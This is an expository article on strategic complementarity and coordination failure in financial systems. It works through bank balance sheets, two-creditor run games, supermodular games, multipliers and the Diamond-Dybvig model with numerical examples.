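# Strategic complementarities and coordination failure in financial systems

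## Banks, creditors and games: the background

Strategic complementarity exists when one party doing more of something makes others want to do more of it too. Banks and their creditors are often in this situation. A depositor has more reason to withdraw when other depositors are withdrawing, and a bank may have more reason to hoard cash when other banks hoard it. Economists use strategic complementarity to explain why a modest loss can grow into a financial crisis. They also use it to explain coordination failure, in which everyone ends up worse off than in another outcome they could have sustained. These explanations rely on some basic bank accounting and game theory.

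### A bank's balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a bank owns on one side and where the money came from on the other. Whelan (2025), in *International Money and Banking*, a set of university lectures, uses these round numbers, in euros:

| Assets | | Debts and equity | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 15 | Short-term debt (deposits) | 100 |
| Long-term loans | 95 | Equity | 10 |
| Total | 110 | Total | 110 |

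The loans are long-term because the bank cannot demand early repayment of, say, a ten-year loan, while the debt is short-term because depositors can withdraw their money whenever they like. Most real banks also borrow from pension funds, other banks and similar institutions. This is called wholesale funding, and some of it is short-term too. Equity, or capital, is what remains for shareholders after debts are subtracted from assets. Bankers and journalists often speak of "holding" capital, as if it were money in the vault, and Whelan warns students against the phrase. This bank's only ready money is the 15 in cash.

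Banks use short-term debt to fund long-term loans, a practice called maturity transformation. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in the Bank of England primer *Bank capital and liquidity*, treat it as an inherent part of banking, since savers want quick access to their money and borrowers need it for years. It works because only a few savers want their money back on an ordinary day.

A bank of this kind can fail in two ways. It is insolvent when its debts exceed its assets, which would happen here if the loans lost more than 10 of their value. It is illiquid when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, whatever its assets may be worth later. Whelan illustrates the difference with a bank that has 150 of assets and 100 of deposits, but only 1 in cash. Its assets exceed its deposits, but its cash cannot cover a withdrawal of 2. Another of his banks has 50 in cash but only 1 of equity, so a loss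 of 2 on its loans makes it insolvent.

A bank that runs short of cash first tries to borrow. If nobody will lend, it has to sell loans, which fetch low prices when sold quickly. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, calls an asset illiquid when selling it today brings in less than the present value of what it will pay later. A fire sale is a forced, hurried sale at a price below that value.

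Suppose the bank in the table can get only 60 cents for each euro of loans it sells quickly, and creditors withdraw 30. Cash covers half of that. To raise the other 15, the bank must sell loans worth 25, and the loss of 10 wipes out its equity. It now has 70 of loans against 70 of debt, so any further withdrawal leaves it with less than it owes the remaining creditors. If creditors had withdrawn 45 instead, the bank would have had to sell 50 of loans, leaving 45 of loans against 55 of debt. Selling every loan would bring its cash to 72 at most, so it could not repay all its creditors at once. The bank was solvent before the withdrawals and no borrower has missed a payment, so the withdrawals alone caused its failure.

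A run is a rush of this sort by creditors who withdraw their money or refuse to renew their loans. A panic run is one that brings down a bank that would have met its debts if its creditors had stayed.

Illiquidity and insolvency are hard to tell apart in practice, because each can cause the other. If creditors suspect that a bank is insolvent, they withdraw their money. The bank then runs short of cash and sells assets at a loss, which reduces its equity. Outsiders also have to rely on the bank's own valuation of its loans. On 29 September 2008 the Irish banks asked their government for help, saying they were solvent and only temporarily short of cash, and the government guaranteed almost all their debts. But as Whelan recounts, the banks were insolvent, and honouring the guarantee cost the state an enormous amount.

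### Creditors and banks as players

Two groups make choices in a banking crisis. The first is the creditors of a single bank, who choose whether to stay or withdraw. Farag and colleagues note that households with insured deposits have little reason to monitor their bank, while wholesale lenders usually renew their loans in quiet times but are very sensitive to bad news and may leave in large numbers.

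The banks are the other set of players. Each decides how much cash to hold, whom to lend to, what to sell and when to pay, and its decisions affect the other banks. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), a popular account of the work of Ben Bernanke, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, describes a case from the 1930s, when the number of American banks halved in three years. Many of the surviving banks feared runs, so they stopped granting new loans and bought assets they could sell quickly. That was prudent for each bank, but it left farms, firms and households without credit. A bank can also belong to both sets of players, because banks are among each other's creditors.

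*Measuring the stability of the banking system* (Covi and Škrinjarić, 2025) models banks whose managers respond to a shock in ways that can make the distress worse. *Beyond the sum of its parts*, a SUERF brief on the same research, reports an average chance of default of 0.7% a year, based on data on UK banks from 2015 to 2024. About a third of that risk comes from amplification, meaning balance-sheet constraints and the banks' own behaviour. These are model estimates for a fairly calm decade, so the one-third share is best treated as approximate.

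### A game between two creditors

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The smallest useful example is a bank with two creditors, each of whom has lent it 10. The bank owns one asset, which pays 24 if the bank keeps it to the end and 14 in a fire sale.

If both creditors stay, they share the 24 and get 12 each. If both withdraw, the bank has to sell, and each gets 7. If only one withdraws, the bank still has to sell, and that creditor gets the full 10 while the other gets the remaining 4. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the creditor whose choice is on the left.

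| | The other stays | The other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 12 | 4 |
| Withdraw | 10 | 7 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do or are expected to do. Here the best response to staying is to stay, since 12 is more than 10, and the best response to withdrawing is to withdraw, since 7 is more than 4. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which each action is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing their action alone. Diamond describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because if everyone expects it, everyone has reason to bring it about.

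There is an equilibrium in which both creditors stay and another in which both withdraw. One staying while the other withdraws is not an equilibrium, because either of them would rather switch. There is also an equilibrium in which each creditor chooses at random and stays with probability 0.6, but the slightest shift in expectations makes one action strictly better. The asset and the debts are the same in both of the main equilibria, but the creditors get 12 each if both stay and only 7 each if both withdraw, which makes both withdrawing a coordination failure.

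In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, a reprint of their 1983 article, Diamond and Dybvig (2000) found the same pattern in a full model of a bank with many depositors.

Philosophers know this kind of game as the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) values a hare at 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag at 4, and hunting stag alone at 0. The creditors' game differs only in that withdrawing pays more when the other creditor stays than when both withdraw. Skyrms still calls this variation a stag hunt because it keeps the tension between mutual benefit and personal risk.

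Although both creditors do better if both stay, a creditor who has no idea what the other will do may still withdraw. If she treats the other's two choices as equally likely, staying brings an average of 8 (12 or 4) and withdrawing an average of 8.5 (10 or 7). This makes the run the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a two-player game where both players face the same payoffs is the one whose action does better against a 50-50 guess.

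The same arithmetic gives the exact amount of confidence a creditor needs. If *p* is the probability that the other stays, then staying is the better choice when

12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 10*p* + 7(1 − *p*),

which holds when *p* is above 0.6. A creditor who is 55% sure of the other should leave, although both of them would be better off staying.

Risk dominance is a property of payoffs and does not by itself predict what people will do, though there is some reason to think they tend toward the risk-dominant choice. Skyrms describes models in which a large population plays the stag hunt repeatedly, with players adapting to what has worked and occasionally changing strategy at random. When these random changes are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. But he also cites experiments in which people hunt stag despite the risk, which he takes as a sign that the simple models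 leave something out.

### When trust is enough

Suppose the only change is that a creditor who gets out alone can put the cash into a bargain elsewhere and end up with 13 instead of 10.

| | The other stays | The other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 12 | 4 |
| Withdraw | 13 | 7 |

Withdrawing is now the best response to either choice. The only equilibrium is for both to withdraw and get 7, though both would prefer 12. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by the same step, raising the payoff for letting down a partner who cooperates. He illustrates the difference with two men in a rowing boat. In the stag hunt, they sit side by side with one oar each, so neither gets anywhere alone, and each will row if he expects the other to. In the prisoner's dilemma, each has a pair of oars, and both are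 so tired that they would rather rest whatever the other does.

In both games the creditors can end up with 7 each when they could have had 12, so an observer who saw only the run could not tell which game they were playing. But the games need different remedies. In the first, a creditor who is more than 60% confident that the other will stay expects to earn more by staying, so it is enough for the creditors to trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a creditor who is certain that the other will stay gains 1 by withdrawing, so the payoffs have to change, for example through a charge of more than 1 for withdrawing.

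A prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when the same parties expect to meet again. Skyrms gives an example in which mutual cooperation pays 3, cheating a cooperator pays 4, and each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another. Against a partner who cooperates until cheated and then retaliates, a player earns 7.5 on average by doing the same and 7 by always cheating. Against a partner who always cheats, the player earns 4 by starting with cooperation and 5 by always cheating. Cooperation therefore depends on each player trusting the other to cooperate.

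Creditors also cannot easily create trust by promising to stay. In the first creditors' game, each creditor wants the other to stay, whatever he or she plans to do. A creditor who stays gets 12 if the other stays and 4 if the other withdraws, while one who withdraws gets 10 or 7. Even someone about to withdraw therefore has a reason to say "I'm staying". The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from a game of this type that an agreement to play the better equilibrium gives the players no information about what they will do. Charness (1998) set out to test this argument in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had already found partial support for it in the laboratory in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*. Talking before the game moved players towards the better equilibrium, but agreements were fragile when each player had a strict preference about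 the other's choice. Past conduct may be better evidence than talk. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports experiments on the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, in which seeing a partner's earlier choices worked better than messages in games where messages ought not to be credible.

Creditors' beliefs about one another's beliefs also matter. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their teacher will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says aloud that the teacher will be late, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but now they all know that the others know.

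The same gap can exist between depositors. Each may know that a bank is sound and still withdraw for fear that the others don't. Diamond argues that a run on a bank that nobody expected to fail needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A newspaper story can be such a trigger even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect other readers to act on it. He adds that it made sense for a bank to have a large lobby or fast tellers, so that a queue would not reach the street, where passers-by might mistake it for a run. Once a run has started, calming each depositor separately is not enough, because each must also know that the others have been calmed.

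## What makes actions strategic complements, and how they magnify shocks

In the first creditors' game, a creditor who withdraws gets 10 instead of 12 if the other stays, and 7 instead of 4 if the other withdraws. The other's withdrawal lowers her payoff whatever she does, but the two withdrawals are strategic complements because her gain from withdrawing rises from −2 to 3 when the other does too.

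Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the term in 1985, in work on competition between a few large firms. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) credit them with it in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) then showed that several seemingly different theories of unemployment all depended on this property, and worked out how it relates to coordination failure.

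### Increasing differences

Let *x* be how much of an action one player takes, *y* how much the others take, and *u*(*x*, *y*) the player's payoff. The actions are strategic complements if, for every *x*′ larger than *x* and every *y*′ larger than *y*,

*u*(*x*′, *y*′) − *u*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *u*(*x*′, *y*) − *u*(*x*, *y*).

The left side is the gain from doing more when the others do a lot, and the right side is the same gain when they do less. Economists call this condition increasing differences. When there are finitely many actions, it is enough to compare each action with the next one up. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) states the condition this way, with a strict inequality.

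The second creditors' game, the prisoner's dilemma, also meets this condition. A creditor gains 1 by withdrawing if the other stays and 3 if the other withdraws. Yet that game has only one equilibrium, so complementarity alone does not produce a stag hunt.

If players can choose any amount, and payoffs change smoothly, the condition becomes a positive (or at least not negative) cross-partial derivative, ∂²*u*/∂*x*∂*y* ≥ 0. Suppose a bank is deciding how many million euros of securities to sell this week, while the other banks sell *y* million each on average. Its payoff is

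*u* = 10*x* − *x*²/2 + *bxy* − *cy*.

The first two terms are the bank's own reasons to sell, which weaken as it sells more. The term *bxy* makes selling each million more valuable when others are selling, perhaps because the price will be lower next week. The last term is the loss the bank suffers from others' sales, however much it sells itself. One more unit of sales adds 10 − *x* + *by* to the payoff, so the bank does best by selling until this reaches zero, at *x* = 10 + *by*. The cross-partial derivative of the payoff and the slope of the best response are both *b*.

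*Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) gives the general rule that the slope of a player's best response is the cross-partial derivative of the payoff *u* divided by −∂²*u*/∂*x*². The divisor is positive whenever each extra unit of the player's own action *x* adds less to the payoff than the one before, so best responses slope upwards exactly when the cross-partial derivative is positive.

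For depositors, the mechanism is usually the risk that the bank will fail. As Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2016) explain in *Mean Field Games of Timing and Models for Bank Runs*, more early withdrawals make the bank more likely to fail, which gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. Vives (2011), in *Strategic Complementarity, Fragility, and Regulation*, uses a simple model in which the bank fails once the share of creditors withdrawing passes a critical level. A creditor who withdraws loses a little if the bank survives and gains if it fails. Milgrom and Roberts count only some versions of the original Diamond–Dybvig model as having strategic complementarities. The property can fail because, once a bank has run out of money, further withdrawals can reduce what each withdrawer collects.

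### A highest and a lowest equilibrium

A game is supermodular if every player's payoff has increasing differences and, when a player chooses several things at once, those choices also complement each other. Topkis, Vives, and Milgrom and Roberts developed the theory of these games, and a small example illustrates most of the reasoning.

Five banks each decide whether to sell. Bank A sells regardless of what the others do. B sells if at least one other bank does, and C if at least two do. D and E sell only if all four others do. If nobody is selling at first and the banks revise their choices, A sells, then B, then C. D and E each see only three others selling, so the process stops there. If all five banks are selling at first, each sees four others selling and has no reason to stop, so this is also an equilibrium.

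One bank's sale never gives another bank a reason to reverse its own, so each bank switches at most once and the upward process must end. It ends at the lowest equilibrium because A must sell in any equilibrium, so B must sell, and then C must too. Starting with every bank selling and working down gives the highest equilibrium by the same argument in reverse.

Milgrom and Roberts proved this for a very wide class of games, including those with continuous choices and many players. They also showed that players who learn from one another's past behaviour, in almost any sensible way, end up between the lowest and highest equilibria. How much this rules out depends on the game. In the first creditors' game, nobody withdraws in the lowest equilibrium and everybody withdraws in the highest, so the bounds exclude nothing. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge such cases.

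The theory is more informative about the direction of change. Suppose bad news makes D more nervous, so that it now sells when three others do. If nobody is selling at first, A, B and C sell as before, then D sells, and then E sells because four others have. The lowest equilibrium rises from three sellers to five, although the news directly affected only D. The highest equilibrium was already five and stays there. In general, a shock that makes the action more attractive can raise the lowest and highest equilibria but never lower them, because the responses that follow can only add to the shock's direct effect.

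The order of moves can matter between the extremes. In the example of the original five banks, D and E might start selling in error. If they reconsider first, each sees only one other seller and stops, after which A, B and C sell, making three sellers in total. If A, B and C react first, D and E each see four other sellers and continue, so all five sell. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, proves that play always ends in an equilibrium if players move only down and then only up, or the reverse. Moving down first leads to the lowest equilibrium that players can reach from that starting point by revising one at a time in any order, while moving up first leads to the highest. As players revise, the gap between these two equilibria can shrink but never widen.

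### The multiplier

Now suppose that many banks follow the selling rule *x* = *a* + *by*, where *a* is what each would sell if the others sold nothing. If the banks are alike, each sells the average amount *s*, so

*s* = *a* + *bs*, and therefore *s* = *a*/(1 − *b*).

With *a* = 10, each bank sells 10 if *b* is zero, 20 if *b* is 0.5 and 100 if *b* is 0.9. The multiplier is 1/(1 − *b*).

The amplification builds in rounds. At *b* = 0.5, each bank first plans to sell 10, then raises this to 15 when it sees the others' plans, then to 17.5, and reaches 19.4 after five rounds, close to the eventual total of 20. At *b* = 0.9, the plans go from 10 to 19 to 27.1, but the eventual total is 100, and they reach 41 after five rounds and 88 after twenty. Stronger complementarity makes the response both larger and slower to finish, so early figures can badly understate the eventual total.

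Sales are also very sensitive to *b* when *b* is high. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles sales from 100 to 200, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 increases them only from 11.1 to 11.8. Predicting the size of a crisis therefore requires a precise measure of how strongly banks respond to each other in the conditions of that crisis.

Complementarities can magnify a shock that hits only one player. Cooper and John define the multiplier by changing one player's payoff and comparing that player's response with the total response of all players. Suppose there are eleven banks, each responding to the average of the other ten with *b* = 0.9, and that some private trouble gives one of them reason to sell 10 more. By their formulas, that bank ends up selling about 17 more and each of the other ten about 8 more. The total is 100, most of it from banks that had no trouble of their own.

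This amplification occurs with a single equilibrium. A straight-line response with a slope below 1 meets the condition *x* = *y* only once, and nobody's expectations jump between outcomes. Complementarity can therefore turn a small loss into a large crisis even when no better equilibrium was available, so the size of a crisis is not evidence that a better equilibrium existed.

In Vives's bank-run model, the complementarity is stronger when the bank has more short-term debt relative to its equity and other stable funds, when a fire sale costs more, and when short-term creditors demand a higher return. Bad public news then has a larger effect than its content would justify.

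The formula doesn't work if *b* is above 1. At *b* = 1.2, it gives sales of −50, but each round of selling would be larger than the last, and sales would grow until the banks had nothing left to sell.

### Three crossings

That limit is one reason to doubt a straight line when sales are large. If the other banks sell little, prices barely move and a bank has little reason to react. If they sell more, falling prices bring it close to the point where its lenders or regulators will step in, and it reacts strongly. Near the top it has few securities left. Its best response then has the shape of an S. Suppose no bank can sell more than 100 in a week:

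| Others sell on average | Best response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 86 |
| 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 92 |

The response is linear between these points, with a slope of 0.2 below 30, 1.8 from 30 to 70, and 0.2 above 70.

The S-shaped curve plots the bank's best response on the vertical axis against the others' sales on the horizontal axis. The 45-degree line marks the points where the bank sells as much as the others do, so with identical banks an equilibrium lies wherever the curve crosses it. The curve starts above the line, crosses below it at 10, back above it at 50, and below it for good at 90.

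At the middle crossing, everyone selling 50 is an equilibrium, since 50 is the best response to 50. If the others sell 52 instead, a bank's best response is 53.6. If all banks respond this way, the next response is 56.5, then 61.7, then 71, and sales end up at 90. Starting from 48, sales fall to 46.4, 43.5 and 38.3, and end up at 10. The middle equilibrium is unstable because the slope there is above 1, which means a bank more than matches any departure by the others and a small disturbance grows. The equilibria at 10 and 90 are stable because the slope there is 0.2 and disturbances die out. Sales that start below 50 therefore settle at 10, and those that start above it settle at 90.

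Now let a shock raise every best response by 1. The lower equilibrium rises from 10 to 11.25 and the upper one from 90 to 91.25, a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. The middle one falls from 50 to 48.75, even though every bank is keener to sell. In *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) cite a general result of this kind by the economist Federico Echenique, who showed that equilibria that move in the opposite direction to the shock are unstable.

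If a larger shock raises every response by 16, the lower equilibrium rises to 30 and meets the middle one. With any further increase, both disappear and sales climb from 30 to the maximum of 100. Once the shock passes and the old curve returns, banks that were selling 100 settle at 90, and they do not return to 10 unless something brings expectations below 50. The multiplier at the lower equilibrium was only 1.25 throughout, so an observer who measured it would have had no warning of the jump.

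Cooper and John give conditions for multiple equilibria in games where all players are alike and responses vary continuously. Complementarity is necessary, because a response curve that never rises can cross the 45-degree line only once. The slope must also reach at least 1 somewhere, but this doesn't guarantee multiple equilibria. After the large shock in the last example, the curve still has its steep stretch but only one equilibrium. Multiple equilibria are guaranteed if the slope is above 1 at an equilibrium, because the curve crosses the line from below there. Since the curve begins above the line and ends below it, it must cross again on each side.

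### Ranking the equilibria

Cooper and John use the term "spillovers" for the effect of others' actions on a player's payoff. Spillovers are separate from complementarity, and they determine whether one equilibrium is better than another. Everyone prefers the equilibrium with more of the action if more of it by others always helps, and the one with less if it always hurts.

If other banks' sales always hurt a bank, every bank is better off in the equilibrium where each sells 10 than in the one where each sells 90, so being at 90 is a coordination failure. When the others sell 10, a bank could sell 90 but chooses to sell 10, so its payoff from selling 10 must be at least as high. Selling 90 while the others sell 10 is in turn better than selling 90 while they also sell 90.

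Banks also sell too much in the equilibrium at 10, because each ignores the harm its sales do to the others. All of them would gain if all sold slightly less. But as in the prisoner's dilemma, trust would not be enough to keep them below 10, and their payoffs would have to change.

The ranking also fails if the others' actions help some players and hurt the rest. Milgrom and Roberts show that the players who are helped then prefer the highest equilibrium, while those who are hurt prefer the lowest. In their example of a new technology, people poorly served by the old one prefer the equilibrium in which the most users switch, and people well served by it prefer the one in which the fewest do.

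### What can look like complementarity

A fall in house prices can make every bank sell at once even if none of them responds to the others. In the selling rule, this common shock is a rise in *a* with *b* at zero. If each bank sells 20, the cause could be *a* = 20 and *b* = 0, or *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.5, so observing banks sell together does not establish complementarity. Researchers need a case in which the interaction changes while the fundamentals do not, or differs between otherwise similar institutions. Among the studies that Vives and Vravosinos list, Chen and colleagues (2010) used the fact that withdrawals cost mutual funds more when their assets are hard to sell, and Hertzberg and colleagues (2011) used an expansion of Argentina's credit registry as a natural experiment.

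Actions can harm others without being strategic complements. In the bank's payoff above, the term −*cy* does not affect how much the bank sells, however large it is, because the bank suffers that loss whatever it does. If *b* is zero, the bank would still sell 10 even if the other banks' sales ruined it. Economists call such an effect an externality. It matters for welfare, but it creates no multiplier unless it also changes the gain from acting.

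A depositor who sees a queue outside a bank may join it because she thinks the people in it know something. She might learn from them in this way even if their withdrawals could not harm the bank. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) distinguishes information externalities of this kind from payoff externalities, where one person's action directly changes what another receives. If the depositor knew everything about the bank's assets, she would have no reason to copy the queue, but she would still have reason to fear it if the withdrawals force a fire sale. The two externalities can also have opposite effects. People may copy their predecessors even though crowding makes the choice less rewarding, as long as it reduces the reward only modestly. In a real run, both usually encourage people to withdraw, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

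Losses can also spread without any bank changing its behavior. If one bank owes another 10 and can pay only 4, its creditor loses 6 and may then be unable to pay a third bank. *Robust Optimal Strategies for Early Liquidation in Financial Systems* (Ahn and Jiang, 2026) describes this as one of the two main channels of contagion. The other is fire sales that lower the price of assets other banks hold. The chain of unpaid debts follows from the contracts and the rules of bankruptcy. It involves strategic complementarity only if a bank that fears such a loss changes its behavior, for instance by refusing to lend, and so gives other banks more reason to refuse as well.

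### The bank that buys when others sell

Whether asset sales are strategic complements or substitutes depends on each bank's payoffs and circumstances, and can differ between banks in the same market and week. When other banks sell large amounts of securities, the price falls, and a bank with plenty of cash may see a bargain. The more the others sell, the less this bank gains from selling and the more it gains from buying, so for it the sales are strategic substitutes. For a bank close to its borrowing limit, the same sales are complements. Banks with plenty of cash therefore complicate any claim that crises depend on complementarity.

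A few such buyers can greatly reduce average sales. Suppose four-fifths of the banks follow the rule 10 + 0.9*y*, where *y* is now average net sales across all banks, and the rest buy half a unit for every unit of *y*. Average net sales are then about 21, compared with 100 if every bank were a seller of the first type. The constrained banks sell about 29 each, and the cash-rich banks buy about 10.5 each. If the cash-rich banks neither bought nor sold, the average would be about 29. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the cash-rich banks not selling, and a smaller part comes from their purchases.

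Such a mixture falls outside the theory of supermodular games. Vives and Vravosinos explain that when two players' actions are both substitutes, reversing the order of one player's actions turns the game into one of complements. That does not work here, because reversing the order of the buyer's actions reverses both players' responses, so the mixture remains. Vives and Vravosinos also caution that most games count as games of complements if researchers may choose the ordering after they know the equilibria. Calling a game one of complements is then of little use for prediction without further facts about the players.

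A bank also may not keep to one type of response. Ahn and Jiang study a bank that must sell assets to pay its debts, can sell some of them early, and wants the plan that does best if the other banks behave in the most damaging way. If early sales have no lasting effect on the price, the bank should sell half early. As the lasting effect grows, it should at first sell less early to avoid a crowded market. Past a tipping point, the danger of a later price collapse outweighs the crowding, and the bank should sell more early. Ahn and Jiang solve for one cautious bank's plan, not an equilibrium among all the banks, so this only suggests how a bank's caution can change direction.

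Such a reversal would raise average sales in the mixed system above from 21 to 80. This assumes that the cash-rich banks stop buying and instead sell 0.9 units for each unit of average sales, even though they still have no need of their own to sell.

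## Coordination failure and the self-fulfilling run

A coordination failure is an equilibrium that is worse for all players than another equilibrium of the same game. Many bank failures do not fit this definition.

If a bank is already insolvent, creditors have reason to withdraw and limit their losses even if all the others stay. Moral hazard is the temptation to take risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. A manager who makes reckless loans because depositors cannot see them may ruin the bank, but the temptation does not depend on what anyone expects other people to do. A prisoner's dilemma differs from a coordination failure because it has no better equilibrium to move to. *Commitment and Equilibrium Bank Runs* (Ennis and Keister, 2007) draws this last distinction for governments that cannot commit to a policy. Most research on that problem concerns cases where the only equilibrium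 is inefficient. In the paper's model of a bank run, the efficient outcome is always an equilibrium, but the government's inability to commit allows a bad equilibrium to exist as well.

In 1983, Diamond and Dybvig published the standard model of a run as a coordination failure. Diamond later worked through it with simple numbers.

### A deposit as insurance

A hundred people each have 1 to invest. The investment returns 2 after two periods, but only 1 if they stop it after one. Twenty-five of the people will need their money after one period, and the other 75 can wait. Nobody knows in advance which group she will be in, and when she finds out, nobody else can check. No insurer could therefore sell a policy against needing cash early, because everyone would claim.

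People who invest alone get 1 if they turn out to be impatient and 2 if they are patient. A bank can narrow this gap by investing the whole 100, paying 1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one period, and dividing what remains among those who wait. If only the 25 impatient depositors withdraw, the bank pays out 32. The remaining 68 grows to 136, which gives each of the 75 patient depositors 1.81.

The average payoff falls from 1.75 to 1.68, so a risk-neutral depositor would turn the bank down. But Diamond assumes that depositors are risk-averse, with a utility of 1 − 1/*c* from consuming *c*, and their expected utility rises from 0.375 to 0.391. The best contract for them sets the later payment at √2 times the earlier one, which, given the bank's budget, means payments of 1.28 and 1.81. Like any insurance, the contract transfers money from the lucky to the unlucky. The bank doesn't need to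 check which depositors are patient, because a patient depositor would rather have 1.81 later than 1.28 now.

The bank serves people in the order they arrive and pays each of them 1.28 until the money runs out. Economists call this sequential service. A depositor's payment can depend on her place in the queue but not on how many people will join behind her, so the bank cannot count the queue before deciding what to pay.

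### Two equilibria and a tipping point

Let *f* be the share of all depositors who withdraw early. The bank must liquidate 1.28*f* of its assets to pay them, and each person who waits receives

2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*).

| Share withdrawing early | Payment for waiting | Gain from withdrawing instead |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.81 | −0.53 |
| 50% | 1.44 | −0.16 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 on average |

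If patient depositors expect only the impatient to withdraw, they wait, and their expectation proves right. If they expect everyone to withdraw, they withdraw too, and that expectation also proves right. In that case, the 100 depositors demand a total of 128 from a bank that can raise only 100, so the bank pays 78 of them in full and the other 22 get next to nothing.

The tipping point is the share of withdrawals at which waiting and withdrawing pay the same:

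1.28 = 2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*)

1.28 − 1.28*f* = 2 − 2.56*f*

*f* = 0.72/1.28 = 0.5625.

A patient depositor who expects more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw should withdraw too. The lecture notes *Bank Runs* point out that a run needs about 42% of the patient depositors to panic, since a quarter of all depositors would withdraw anyway. There is also an equilibrium in which exactly 56.25% withdraw, but it is unstable, like the middle crossing of the S-shaped curve.

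Withdrawals are strategic complements until about 78% of depositors have withdrawn and the bank is empty. After that, further withdrawals only lengthen the queue for the same money, so the average gain from joining it falls from 1.28 to 1. Milgrom and Roberts noted this exception. A run is still possible because the gain remains positive.

If *R* is the long-run return and *r* the early payment, the tipping point is (*R* − *r*)/(*r*(*R* − 1)). When *R* is 2, the tipping point is 82% for an early payment of 1.1 and 33% for one of 1.5. An early payment of 1 would make the bank immune to runs, but depositors would then get only what they could have had by investing alone. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that a simple deposit contract that is safe from runs provides no liquidity service.

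A run is worse for everyone in expectation, before depositors know their needs or their places in the queue. Once these are known, an impatient depositor near the front of the queue is no worse off, because they get 1.28 with or without a run.

The same bank can also suffer runs that are not coordination failures. Suppose depositors learn, before they choose, that the investment will return 1.3 instead of 2. Even if only the 25 impatient depositors withdraw, waiting pays 1.18, less than withdrawing does, so every patient depositor withdraws whatever she expects of the others. Depositors receive 100 in total, but would have received about 120 if the patient ones had waited. The run is the only equilibrium once the return drops below about 1.41. If the return is only 0.5, the assets are worth more liquidated than kept, and the run wastes nothing.

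The depositors need not be households, either. Diamond and Dybvig note that a firm with illiquid projects and short-term bonds is exposed in the same way if each lender expects the others not to renew. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren’t Madness* describes such a case, the collapse of the asset-backed commercial paper market in the second half of 2007. Banks had set up vehicles that used much shorter-term borrowing to buy mortgage securities and other assets.

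### Does the panic cause the failure?

To get from this model to the claim that panics bring down sound banks takes several premises, all of them open to dispute.

A run is possible partly because the bank's assets fetch less in a quick sale than depositors can demand, here 100 against 128. When the run is on one bank among many, a sound bank may be able to avoid selling assets by borrowing against its good loans. But Diamond and Dybvig's single bank represents the whole industry, and its withdrawals are money leaving the system, so no other bank has spare cash to lend. A central bank could lend in either case, and this could prevent a run if depositors were sure that it would lend.

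The bank must also keep paying 1.28 until it has nothing left. Most of the later theory came from the objection that the bank could instead close its doors or pay less as the queue grows. The answer to that objection depends on exactly who knows what.

A run also requires patient depositors to expect many withdrawals. The model does not explain why they would. Either this expectation or its opposite would prove correct if depositors held it, and people who had expected many withdrawals a period earlier would never have deposited.

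Finally, the bank must have been able to pay if depositors had waited. Diamond and Dybvig guarantee this by making the investment riskless, so every run in their model is a panic. Real depositors often have bad news to react to. The lecture notes describe a model by Chari and Jagannathan (1988) in which uninformed depositors take a long queue as a sign of bad loans, and one by Allen and Gale (1998) in which a run is an efficient response to a bad economy. Historical evidence is needed to determine how often each explanation applies. The 1983 model shows only that a panic can destroy a sound bank. This matters because a failed bank's poor condition after a run does not prove that it was unsound before the run.

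### Changing the contract

The simplest change is to suspend payments. Suppose Diamond's bank announces that it will serve 25 people in the first period and then close until the second. However many people queue, those who wait will get 1.81. Patient depositors therefore have no reason to run, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. Any cutoff from 25% up to the tipping point of 56.25% leaves enough to make waiting worthwhile.

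Suspending withdrawals works because the bank knows how many people need cash. If 60 people need it in some years, a bank that must close by the 56th withdrawal will refuse some of them. Diamond and Dybvig prove that when the number varies unpredictably, no contract that pays people as they arrive can match ideal insurance, which would pay everyone in need the same amount, and less in years when many are in need. A bank that adjusts its payments along the queue treats people with equal needs unequally, while a bank that keeps them fixed puts the whole burden on those who wait. Diamond and Dybvig proposed deposit insurance backed by taxes as a remedy.

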